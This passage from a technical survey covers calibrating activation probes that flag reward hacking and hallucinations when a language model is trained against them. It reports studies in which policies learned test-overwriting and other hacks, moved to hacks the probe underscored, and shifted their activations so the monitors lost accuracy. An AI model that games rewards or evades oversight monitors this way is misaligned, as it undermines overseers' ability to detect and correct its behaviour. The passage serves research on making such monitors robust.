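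Variance may exaggerate the damage, since a few huge but very rare weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, study the typical error instead. They prove that a sample of roughly exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the log-weights stay close to their average. One of their examples resembles a response made of coin flips. If the old policy's coin lands heads 50% of the time and the new policy's 60%, the divergence is 0.02 nats per flip, or about 10 nats for 500 flips. The KL rule gives a sample size of about 24,000, while the variance would suggest 330 million.

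The proviso about the log-weights matters because their spread affects how many rollouts are needed. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem is more precise than the exp(KL) rule in its abstract. If s is the typical spread of the log-weights, exp(KL + O(s)) rollouts are sufficient and exp(KL − O(s)) are necessary. In the log-normal model, s is about 3.2 at 5 nats. Adding one spread to the exponent raises the estimate from exp(5) = 148 rollouts to about 3,500, so 10,000 old rollouts might still support a rough estimate, despite an effective sample size below one. At 10 nats, the same margin gives 1.9 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) links the two measures by noting that exp(KL) can never exceed the average squared weight, though it can be far smaller. By either measure, the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially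 with the divergence.

Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, which considers only the new policy's behaviour during the event. For estimating a hack rate, the relevant shift is therefore how far the hacks have moved. If the old hack rate is ρ₀ and the new hacks are K nats away from the old ones, the required sample is about exp(K) / ρ₀ rollouts. With K = 5, that is about 740 rollouts if the old policy hacked 20% of the time and about 15,000 if it hacked 1% of the time.

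The effective sample size that a team calculates from its own weights can be misleadingly high. If the sample contains none of the heavily weighted responses, its weights will be fairly even, and the formula can't return a value below 1 for any sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against judging accuracy by the sample variance for much the same reason. Their lower bound suggests a better check, averaging the raw weights. The true average is 1, but a sample that is far too small will probably give much less. In the log-normal model at 20 nats, the weights of 10,000 rollouts would usually average around 0.01, a sign that the old rollouts contain almost none of what the policy now writes.

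### How far real training runs move

Reinforcement learning changes few tokens, but the changes are large enough to matter. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares the next-token probabilities of the original Qwen2.5-32B and its trained versions at every position in the trained models' responses. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for one trained with the more restrictive SimpleRL recipe.

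The team then let the original model write answers to competition mathematics problems and swapped in the trained model's choice of token wherever the two disagreed strongly. For SimpleRL, changing an average of 38 tokens per response raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. For DAPO, changing 280 tokens raised it from 8% to 44%. The study doesn't report KL for whole responses, but if each changed token contributed 0.2 nats, the totals would be 7.6 nats for SimpleRL and 56 for DAPO, so importance weighting can fail even when the trained model agrees with the original on almost every token.

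Some of the divergence has little to do with the label. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measured KL at each token position on 500 mathematics problems and found it was largest at the start of the response and fell sharply afterwards, because training had shifted probability towards particular opening tokens. A policy that learns to begin every answer with the same phrase changes the weight of every old rollout, even if the phrase has nothing to do with cheating.

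In the Countdown experiment described earlier, a calibration team needs to correct only a small part of the divergence. If training had just made correct answers more common, raising accuracy from 28.6% to 53.5%, the divergence would have been 0.14 nats and the old rollouts would have kept 77% of their effective sample size. Almost all the loss of effective sample size from weighting whole responses would come from changes in wording. Ideally the team would weight by pₜ(h, y) / p₀(h, y), which isn't affected by wording changes that leave the activation h and label y the same. But the team can estimate only pₜ(h) from unlabelled rollouts, and averaging the response weights of similar rollouts doesn't remove the noise in those weights.

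The same problem occurs on a much shorter timescale in many reinforcement learning systems, which save time by generating rollouts with a copy of the policy that lags a few updates behind, then correct for the lag with importance weights. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with rollouts 10 updates old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. After that, the policy's KL divergence from the rollout policy spiked and accuracy dropped abruptly. These runs had no KL penalty, and the collapse reinforces itself because noisy updates push the policy further from the rollout policy. A probe's calibration set doesn't cause this feedback, but it may be hundreds of updates old.

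### Clipping hides the rollouts that matter most

Engineers usually respond to extreme weights by limiting them. They cap each weight at a maximum, drop the rollouts that exceed it, or "flatten" the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Another option is to divide by a mixture of the two policies,

πₜ / (α · π₀ + (1 − α) · πₜ),

which can't exceed 1/(1 − α), or 10 when α = 0.9. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) adjusts the weights to reach a chosen effective sample size.

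All of these methods introduce bias, and for a hacking probe the bias leads to underestimating hacks. The largest weights go to rollouts that the policy has learned to write much more often, which are probably the ones that earn high reward and that the probe misses. In the table above, the 20 unflagged hacks each have a weight of 7.6. Capping all weights at 2 raises the effective sample size from 508 to 874, which makes the estimate look more trustworthy, but it lowers the estimated hack rate from the correct 21.9% to 12.1% and the estimated share of hacks among unflagged rollouts from 16% to 4.9%.

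Length-normalised weights, which average the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it, have a different bias. *VESPO* (2026) points out that they give a short and a long response the same weight if their averages match, although their true weights differ. With an average log-ratio of 0.01, a 100-token response should have a weight of 2.7 and a 1,000-token response a weight of about 22,000, but both get 1.01. Using the ratio of a single token instead of the whole response also reduces the noise, but according to *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the resulting error grows as the policies diverge. For a probe that reads the last token, that ratio would leave out any change in how likely the policy is to write the preceding tokens.

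Clipping can be a reasonable compromise when the policy has moved only slightly. In Huang and colleagues' tests, capping whole-response weights at 8 delayed the collapse longer than other ways of clipping or dropping the weights, but did not prevent it.

### A linear probe may ignore its weights

Even accurate weights may have no effect on the probe, because a linear boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels are, when there are at least as many dimensions as examples. This is the case for a probe with 4,096 inputs and 2,000 labelled rollouts.

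On separable data, logistic regression without regularisation has no best solution. Once the boundary classifies every example correctly, making the weight vector w longer always lowers the loss, because it pushes every score closer to 0 or 1. As w grows, the few examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss, and the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so counting one of them ten times doesn't move it.

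Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, confirmed this in experiments. On two separable clouds of points, logistic regression approached the same boundary whatever the class weights. They then trained neural networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios it had disappeared by the end. Networks trained with different class weights eventually made the same predictions about as often as networks trained with the same class weights and different random seeds. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise paraphrases. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect fades.

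Regularisation is one remedy. An L2 penalty on the squared length of w stops w from growing forever, so the probe has to compromise between examples, and the importance weights affect that compromise. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of importance weighting, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They were uneasy about this remedy because it makes the influence of the importance weights depend on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment with similar results.

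A better option for calibration is to leave the direction of w unchanged and apply the importance weights only when fitting Platt scaling. For this fit, the team holds some labelled rollouts out of the probe's training set and replays them through the current model. Platt scaling has only two parameters and the held-out scores overlap between classes, so it can't separate the data perfectly and the importance weights affect the result. Fitting two parameters also takes far fewer effective rollouts than fitting the probe's 4,096. Platt scaling is useful even without a shift, because an unregularised probe trained on separable data is severely overconfident. It can't fix a probe that no longer ranks rollouts correctly, and the correction is only as reliable as the importance weights.

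### Reweighted reward models

The closest published test of this is on reward models, which are classifiers trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses is better. Like a probe, a reward model is usually trained on the original policy's responses and then scores responses from a policy that moves steadily away from the original. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model during the run on the original comparisons, weighting each pair by the product of the ratios for its two responses. The method requires no new responses or labels.

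The first test was a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the exact weights could be used. The first reward model was accurate near the starting policy but quickly became inaccurate as the policy moved, and ordinary training stalled. With reweighted reward models, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

For language models, they generated about 278,000 pairs of responses and used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and answer short requests, and retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They then used the same large model to measure how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses.

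| Win rate against reference responses | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (three seeds) | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short requests, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are substantial, but it isn't clear that the weights produced them. At the start of each new round, the method also resets the KL penalty's reference model to the latest policy, which lets the policy move further. In a single-seed comparison on Pythia 1B, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Changing the reference without reweighting therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the two-round gain.

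The weights were also almost equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to control the variance. A response that had become 485 million times as likely (a log-ratio of 20) would count for only 2% more than one whose probability hadn't changed. The team compares this to averaging the log-ratio over tokens, but averaging over their 106-token responses would mean a power of about 0.009. Powers up to 0.03 also beat standard training, with no clear trend. To show how much even this slight reweighting contributes, they would also need to retrain the reward model with equal weights and compare the results.

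Their choice of such a small power is understandable, because their plot of reward against KL divergence extends to 80 nats, far beyond the range where exact weights are usable, and their bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. They measured success by win rates rather than calibration, so their results show no obvious harm from mild reweighting but don't show that it keeps a probe's probabilities accurate.

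### Matching features can match the wrong classes

Another family of methods transforms the activations instead of reweighting the examples. These methods learn a transformation that makes activations from old and new rollouts hard to distinguish, often by training it against a second network that classifies them as old or new. A probe trained on the transformed old activations might then also work on the transformed new ones.

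*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with the positive cases in the upper half. The new inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with the positive cases in the lower half. A single rule can classify both sets perfectly. Shifting both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions identical, but it puts the old positives on top of the new negatives. Any classifier is then wrong about each point in exactly one of the two sets, so its two error rates add up to 100%. *DIRL* (2020) calls this failure "cross label matching".

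Different base rates guarantee some error even without such bad luck. If the transformed activations have the same distribution before and after training, the probe must flag the same share of rollouts in both cases. In the running example, 20% of old rollouts and 2% of new ones are hacks, so a probe that flags 20% of both is wrong on at least 18% of the new rollouts. Flagging fewer rollouts lowers that minimum but adds at least as much error on the old ones, so the two error rates always sum to at least 18%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum, which is only 3.4% here but applies to any number of classes and to imperfect alignment. The original probe, with no alignment, was wrong on 6% of old rollouts and 5.1% of new ones.

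The error bound gets worse as the features are aligned more closely, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues call feature-alignment methods fundamentally flawed when base rates differ. They instead reweight the old classes to match the new base rate before aligning the features. But they estimate that base rate from the classifier's confusion matrix, and a policy that has learned to avoid the probe makes that estimate wrong too.

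## What happens when the probe's score feeds back into training?

The corrections so far treat the policy's new rollouts as fixed and adjust the probe to fit them. When the probe's score is part of the reward, adjusting the probe also changes the reward, and training on the new reward changes the rollouts. So even a probe calibrated perfectly on the current rollouts can be miscalibrated on later ones. Performative prediction is the theory of such feedback loops.

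### Predictors that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) starts from the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate when it predicts that a borrower is likely to default. The higher rate then makes default more likely. In the paper's notation, θ is the predictor's parameters (w and b for a probe), and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that predictor. When a probe's score is part of the reward, D(θ) is the distribution of activations and labels in rollouts from a policy trained against probe θ.

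A probe is performatively stable if refitting it on the data it produces gives the same probe again:

θ_S minimises E[ℓ(h, y; θ)], with (h, y) drawn from D(θ_S).

A probe is performatively optimal if no other probe would do better on the data that the other probe would produce:

θ_O minimises E[ℓ(h, y; θ)], with (h, y) drawn from D(θ).

In the first definition the data stay fixed while θ varies. In the second they move with θ.

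The stable and optimal predictors can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In one of the example's two symmetric cases, a predictor with parameter θ gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ. The stable predictor has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one, which has the lowest squared error, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable predictor gives heads a 75% chance, which matches how often they come up. The optimal predictor gives them an 83% chance, but they come up only 77% of the time. It is overconfident, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188), because a prediction further from 50% makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A team that needs true probabilities should therefore aim for the stable predictor.

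Both definitions depend only on the probe's loss, so a probe can meet them while the policy behaves badly. If the policy hacks in every rollout, a probe that always outputs 1 has zero loss, and it is both stable and optimal as long as the policy keeps hacking. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data there never contradict the predictor. They also distinguish lowering the loss by learning the current data better from lowering it by steering the data towards something easier to predict. Trainers who penalise hacks are steering the data on purpose, so they have to track the hack rate as well as the probe's loss.

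### When repeated retraining settles down

The natural response to a stale probe is to collect new labelled rollouts, refit the probe, put the new version into the reward and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a unique stable point under three conditions.

The first limits how strongly the data respond to the predictor. The data have sensitivity ε if, for any two predictors,

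W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the points of one data set to turn it into the other. The loss must also be strongly convex with constant γ, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as (γ/2)‖θ‖² and so has one well-defined minimum. Finally, it must be smooth with constant β, so that a small change in the data or in θ changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much. After k rounds of retraining,

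‖θ_k − θ_S‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ_S‖.

Retraining therefore converges whenever ε < γ/β. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds bring the probe about a thousand times closer to the stable point. This limit can't be raised, because for any sensitivity at or above γ/β, retraining never settles in some cases. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that standard convergence results still require sensitivity to be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

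Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on the credit records of 18,357 people, assuming that applicants would adjust three of their ten features to look safer to a bank. They refitted a regularised logistic regression after each round of adjustments. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants' sensitivity to the model was low and failed to converge when it was high.

For a probe, γ comes mainly from the L2 penalty on w, because without regularisation the loss on separable data has almost no curvature near the best fit. The smoothness constant β grows with the length of the activations. With 4,096 standardised numbers per activation and γ = 1, the formula that Perdomo and colleagues use for logistic regression gives a β of about 1,025. Convergence is therefore guaranteed only for sensitivities below 0.001, though retraining may well converge above that. Refitting only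 the two parameters of Platt scaling avoids the long vectors but keeps the probe's direction fixed.

The sensitivity ε depends on the policy and on how the trainers use the score. By the formula for the optimal policy, a penalty of λ times the score lowers a response's log-probability by λs/τ before rescaling. A larger penalty or a smaller KL coefficient therefore makes the policy respond more strongly to any change in the probe. Penalties with a threshold can be worse, because a tiny change in the probe can push many similar rollouts past the threshold and change their reward by the full penalty. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

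The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the predictor now in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that the basic setting has no memory, so the environment reacts to each predictor as if it were the first. The exact optimal policy meets this assumption because its formula contains only the reference model and the current reward. But a real policy starts each update from its last checkpoint, so a hack it learned under an old probe is still there when a new probe replaces the old one.

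### A toy case with two kinds of hack

A small invented example shows both outcomes. Suppose that two kinds of hack pay equally and that the reference model writes them equally often. After each round the team retrains the probe, which then penalises each kind in proportion to its latest share of all hacks. If the first kind has a share of s, its penalty is λs and the other's is λ(1 − s). The policy then trains until it reaches the optimum, where the odds of the first kind against the second are exp(−λ(2s − 1)/τ). With k = λ/τ, the next share is

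s′ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(2s − 1))).

| Round | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 4, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The shares converge to one half when k = 1, but when k = 4 they swing between about 0.02 and 0.98, and the probe always penalises the hack that the policy has just abandoned. Near s = 0.5, each round multiplies the distance from one half by −k/2, so the distance shrinks only if k is below 2. The penalty of 3τ in the earlier running example would give k = 3 here, and the shares would end up swinging between 0.07 and 0.93.

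In the last column, the team applies a simple remedy: it averages the latest share equally with the value it used in the previous round. This raises the boundary from 2 to 6, but makes the probe slower to react to changes unrelated to the probe. Even where the shares settle, both hacks remain in use.

In a real run, much of the change has other causes, such as the policy getting better at the task. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model this as a mixture,

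D_t(θ) = (1 − α) · D(θ) + α · P_t,

where P_t drifts on its own and α is its share of the data. The condition for convergence relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so if half of the data ignores the predictor, retraining tolerates twice the sensitivity. The same happens in the toy case, where the boundary rises from 2 to 4 if half of the hacks always keep an even split.

But now the stable point moves. Lee and Zrnic compare retraining with using each round's stable predictor. Retraining's total extra loss is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the distance the stable point travels, so retraining keeps up with slow outside drift but lags behind fast drift. In their credit simulations, when outside factors determined a larger share of the data, retraining did better if that share stayed fixed and worse if it jumped at random every round.

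The mixture fits reinforcement learning only loosely, because a task reward and a probe penalty act on the same rollouts and their effects on a response's probability multiply. The closest match would be a run in which trainers apply the penalty to only some prompts. Even then, training on prompts with the penalty would affect responses to those without it, and vice versa, because the model uses the same weights for both.

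### Countdown with the probe as the reward

Experiments that use a probe in the reward mostly test a simpler situation, in which the trainers fit the probe once and then train the policy against it. In the Countdown study, Yeung and Ramaswamy replaced the checker's verdict with the probe's estimate of whether the answer was correct. They still logged the verdict but didn't use it. Run A started from the model that had already trained on the checker's verdicts and had generated the rollouts used to train the probe. Run B started from the model before any reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 100 steps.

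| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: checker | Run B: probe | Run B: checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A the two averages stayed close for about 30 steps before they parted, so a team that checked calibration at step 30 would have found nothing wrong. In run B they separated within 20 steps. The final models did even worse when tested on their first answers. The accuracy of run A's model was 23.6%, down from 55.0% for the model it started from, and run B's fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. (The checker gives 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer, which probably explains why the logged averages are higher.)

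Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to the probe having partly learned to recognise a style of reasoning that tended to accompany correct answers in its training data. They counted how many of seven stylistic features each rollout contained. At least three appeared in 12.5% of wrong answers from the model trained on the checker's verdicts, and in all wrong answers from run B's final model. The correlation between the number of features and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

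This violates the label-shift assumption, which requires wrong answers to look the same as before. The comparison is between two models trained separately from the same starting point, but run B's logged averages show the same violation within a single run. At step 0, the average score was 0.47 and at least 70% of answers were wrong, so wrong answers can't have averaged more than 0.67. At step 99, at least 83% were wrong, so even if every correct answer scored 1, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.988. Maximum likelihood estimation, which assumes that scores within each class keep their old distribution, would have estimated that the policy was nearly always right.

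The role of the probe's direction inside the model may also have changed. Before these runs, adding that direction to the model's activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random one. After run A, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction added than with a random one. This evidence is weak because the test used only about 100 prompts, and most of the difference came from the random direction lowering accuracy.

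### Hallucination probes on a frozen base model

A much larger experiment, reported in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), had a better outcome. It trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to deal with its own false claims. One probe marks out factual claims in the model's text, and a second estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy can stand by it, retract it or correct it. Two other probes supply the reward by estimating whether a retraction or correction has resolved the problem. During training, these reward probes read the activations of the frozen base model as it processes the policy's text.

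After 360 steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, as judged by a stronger model with web search. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the text and choosing the best of 32 attempts, but the policy on its own also hallucinated 10% less. It made about 63 checkable claims per response both before and after training, so it did not improve by making fewer claims.

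Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes by having them choose the best of 32 attempts by the trained policy, using either the base model's activations or the policy's own. The share of hallucinations that the policy corrected or retracted was practically the same with either set of activations, and it had risen over the course of training. So the reward probes were still good at ranking responses after the policy had trained on their scores. This comparison used a single seed and tested only the choice of the top response, which doesn't depend on whether the scores were accurate as probabilities.

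The paper's best-known figure, an AUROC of 0.94, is for the probe that detects hallucinations. It comes from validation data, and the policy never trained against that probe. On the trained policy's text, with a fixed threshold of 0.7, the monitoring system had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 with corrections inserted into the text, and 0.88 and 0.61 without them. These results don't show a decline from 0.94, because precision and recall at one threshold measure something different from AUROC. The later test also used the trained policy's activations and relied on another probe to find the claims, which a large language model had marked in the validation data.

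Precision gives a rough check of calibration. If a probe is calibrated, the precision of its flags equals the average score of the flagged cases, which must lie between 0.7 and 1 when the threshold is 0.7. The precisions of 0.85 and 0.88 fall in that range, but so would those of many miscalibrated probes.

### Penalties for test-overwriting

In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, the task reward favours the behaviour that the probe penalises. In an early version of the experiment, from December 2025, a probe used as a penalty kept hacking near 0% in three runs of 200 steps, with no more than three hacking rollouts in any run, although it was only about 80% accurate during training. But the model learned to hack in one of three runs with a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. Across all the probes and language-model judges in those experiments, monitor accuracy fell by about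 16 points in runs that ended in hacking and changed little in the others.

A pure label shift can produce the whole 16-point drop, because accuracy depends on the base rate of hacks. A probe that catches 79% of hacks and passes 95% of honest rollouts is 95% accurate when no rollout is a hack and 79% accurate when every rollout is. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy had learned to avoid the monitors.

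In a follow-up in November 2026, Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds for up to 400 steps. The simple probe penalty now failed in most runs, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the model had before training. To isolate the effect of the changed weights, they scored the same rollouts with activations from the base model and from the policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the policy's activations were on average 0.24 lower than those from the base model's (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37).

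The policy consistently moved first to hacks that the probe already scored too low, and its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. The first stage changes the distribution of hacks, which importance weights could in principle correct for. The second changes the map from text to activation, which the earlier derivation of the three kinds of shift assumed was fixed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found that monitors keep working when they are used only to lower the reward, so the two studies disagree on whether a penalty alone can shift a policy's activations.

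Recall fell in another of their environments, where the model writes biographies and earns reward for detail even if the facts are made up. The probe caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run. If the false positive rate had stayed at 5%, a team estimating the hack rate from flag counts would have reported about 40% of the true rate.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of whether it would work. Simulated monitors that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for the policy to learn. When the monitor was 90% accurate, a hack earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A second monitor was not a reliable check on the first, either. When training lowered the accuracy of one language-model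 judge by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%.

Wong and colleagues found a tradeoff in how strong to make the penalty. When penalties were larger relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, fewer runs ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's scores drifted more (−0.24, with drift counted as negative). With the heaviest penalty proportional to the score, 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. Dropping flagged rollouts eliminated the drift in activations, but some of those runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

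### What could explain the different outcomes?

Training length can't be the whole explanation, since the Countdown runs went wrong within 20 to 40 steps and the hallucination probes still worked after 360. It may explain part of the gap between the two coding experiments, because the second ran for twice as long. Prasad and colleagues think it plausible that further training would break their probes.

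The probe's training data probably matter more in the coding case. The 2025 probe was trained on models that already hacked through this loophole and similar ones, while the standard probe in the follow-up was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on rollouts from three unmonitored runs of the same environment, it suppressed hacking. The activations did not drift at all with the same three seeds. With seven new seeds, hacking stayed low, but the scores drifted by 0.32, as much as with the standard probe. A team that judged its probe by the low hack rate would have missed that its probabilities were becoming inaccurate.

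The experiments also differed in which model's activations the probe read. The hallucination study used a frozen base model, the coding follow-up used the policy itself, and the Countdown runs used a reference model that the trainers reloaded from the latest checkpoint every round. Freezing the reference model might not have prevented the clearest failure in Countdown, though, because that failure was a change in the text.

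The rest of the reward also differed. In Countdown, the probe's score was the entire reward. Prasad and colleagues multiplied it by two other scores, for legibility and for staying on topic, and kept retractions and corrections near a set ratio, so unnatural text received little reward even when the probe's score was high. The tests in the coding environment instead encouraged hacks by giving them full credit.

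Policies may also exploit a probe when honest success is too hard. A model can always retract a doubtful claim, but the small Countdown model could solve only about half of its problems. Wong and colleagues have some direct evidence for this explanation. Every unmonitored run learned to hack on their standard problems, but only 60% did on an easier set, and hacking was also less frequent when a monitor was in use. Otherwise these explanations remain guesses, because the studies differ in model, task and probe. Training on one task against the same probe, which would read a frozen model's activations in half the runs and the live policy's in the other half, would at least show whose activations to read.

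### Limiting what the policy can gain from the score

Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two designs in which the checker's verdict still determines most of the reward. The first multiplies the verdict by the probe's score, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.1 regardless of that score. After 100 steps, 61.7% of final answers were correct, compared with 60.7% after training on the verdict alone. Accuracy did not collapse, but the difference is too small to count as an improvement.

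The second design uses the probe as a filter. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the trainers keep the four with the highest scores and reward them according to the verdict as usual. Accuracy on first answers was 59.8%, against 58.3% without the filter, which is again within the noise. This design discourages the policy from fooling the probe, because a wrong answer with a high score is kept and earns less reward than the correct ones. However, the average number of answers per response still fell from 1.83 to 0.91. That changes the text the probe scores, so even a filter can make old calibration data unrepresentative.

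A third design exists only as a proposal. Many training algorithms judge a response by how far its reward exceeds a baseline, usually the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest using the probe's average score on those other responses instead:

advantage of response i = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σ sⱼ, summed over j ≠ i,

where G is the number of responses. Because the baseline doesn't depend on response i, it leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the noise. The policy gains nothing by raising its scores, and a badly calibrated probe makes training noisier without pointing it in the wrong direction.

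*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) applies a similar idea. It estimates the value of responses during reinforcement learning with a linear probe on the policy's own activations. Refitting the probe takes little enough compute that it can be done as training goes on. On Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the target values, and none of the seven neural networks tried in its place had a higher one.

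All of these designs need a reward that the policy can't cheat. Countdown's checker provides one. In the coding environment, the policy can cheat the tests, so multiplying the test result by a correctness score would still reward any hack that the probe scored as correct.

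## What can be guaranteed when the shift is chosen to defeat the probe?

Wong and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, even when the monitor is highly accurate. A cautious team might therefore want a guarantee that holds whatever the policy learns to do. Very few such guarantees exist without new labels, and each depends on an assumption that reinforcement learning can break.

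### Two runs with the same flags

Suppose the probe in the running example flags 12% of current rollouts, and the team somehow knows its false positive rate is still 0.05. Both of these invented situations are consistent with those two rates.

| Per 1,000 rollouts | 8.2% are hacks | 20% are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged | 74 | 80 |
| Honest rollouts flagged | 46 | 40 |
| Hacks missed | 8 | 120 |
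| Honest rollouts passed | 872 | 760 |
| *True positive rate* | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| *Share of unflagged that are hacks* | 0.9% | 14% |

No method that uses only flags can distinguish these two cases, because both produce 120 flags per 1,000 rollouts. More rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of the same 12% flag rate. Estimating the base rate from the old confusion matrix gives 8.2% in both cases, because this method assumes that the probe still catches 90% of hacks. Labelling the flagged rollouts would help little, because 62% of them are hacks in one case and 67% in the other.

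When the probe flags 12% of rollouts, the true hack rate must be at least 7.4%, which is the rate if the probe catches every hack. But the rate could be as high as 100% if the probe now catches only 12% of hacks. If the team could guarantee a true positive rate of at least 0.40, the hack rate would have to be between 7.4% and 20%.

### Full activations do not settle the question

Unlabelled activations reveal only pₜ(h), even though an activation contains far more information than a flag. The hack rate also depends on pₜ(y | h), which could be any function with values between 0 and 1 without changing the activations the team sees. Estimating the hack rate therefore requires an assumption that connects the new rollouts to the old labels.

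Covariate shift is the most popular such assumption, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that it is not enough to guarantee accuracy on new inputs. The proof uses two ways of labelling the inputs that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one. In both cases, a learner gets the same labelled old inputs and unlabelled new inputs. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates on the new inputs under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Covariate shift holds in both cases because the old and new data share no inputs, so no input changes its label.

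This matters in practice because activations behave in much the same way. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so one from the calibration set will almost never recur exactly. Assuming that its label would stay the same therefore helps little unless nearby activations also have similar labels.

Ben-David and colleagues consider two further assumptions: that the classifiers in use can barely distinguish the old inputs from the new ones, and that a single classifier has a low error rate on both. Adding either one to covariate shift is not enough for a guarantee, but the two together are enough even without covariate shift. A team can use unlabelled activations to check whether the inputs are similar, but not whether one probe would work on both old and new rollouts, which a new kind of hack puts in doubt.

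They also show how badly reweighting can go wrong. In their example, old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are positive except in a narrow band near the top. All the new inputs lie in the thin strip above that band. The classifier is a single cutoff that calls everything below it positive, so the ordinary fit puts the cutoff at the bottom of the band and calls the strip negative. A reweighted fit concentrates on the strip, where the old labels are positive. This reduces the error from 100% to almost zero if the new labels there are also positive, but raises it from zero to almost 100% if they are negative, and the learner has the same data in both cases.

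The policy's own response probabilities are extra information that these theorems don't use. A team can use them to calculate how common each old response has become, but they don't provide labels for hacks missing from the calibration set.

### The worst case is not a forecast

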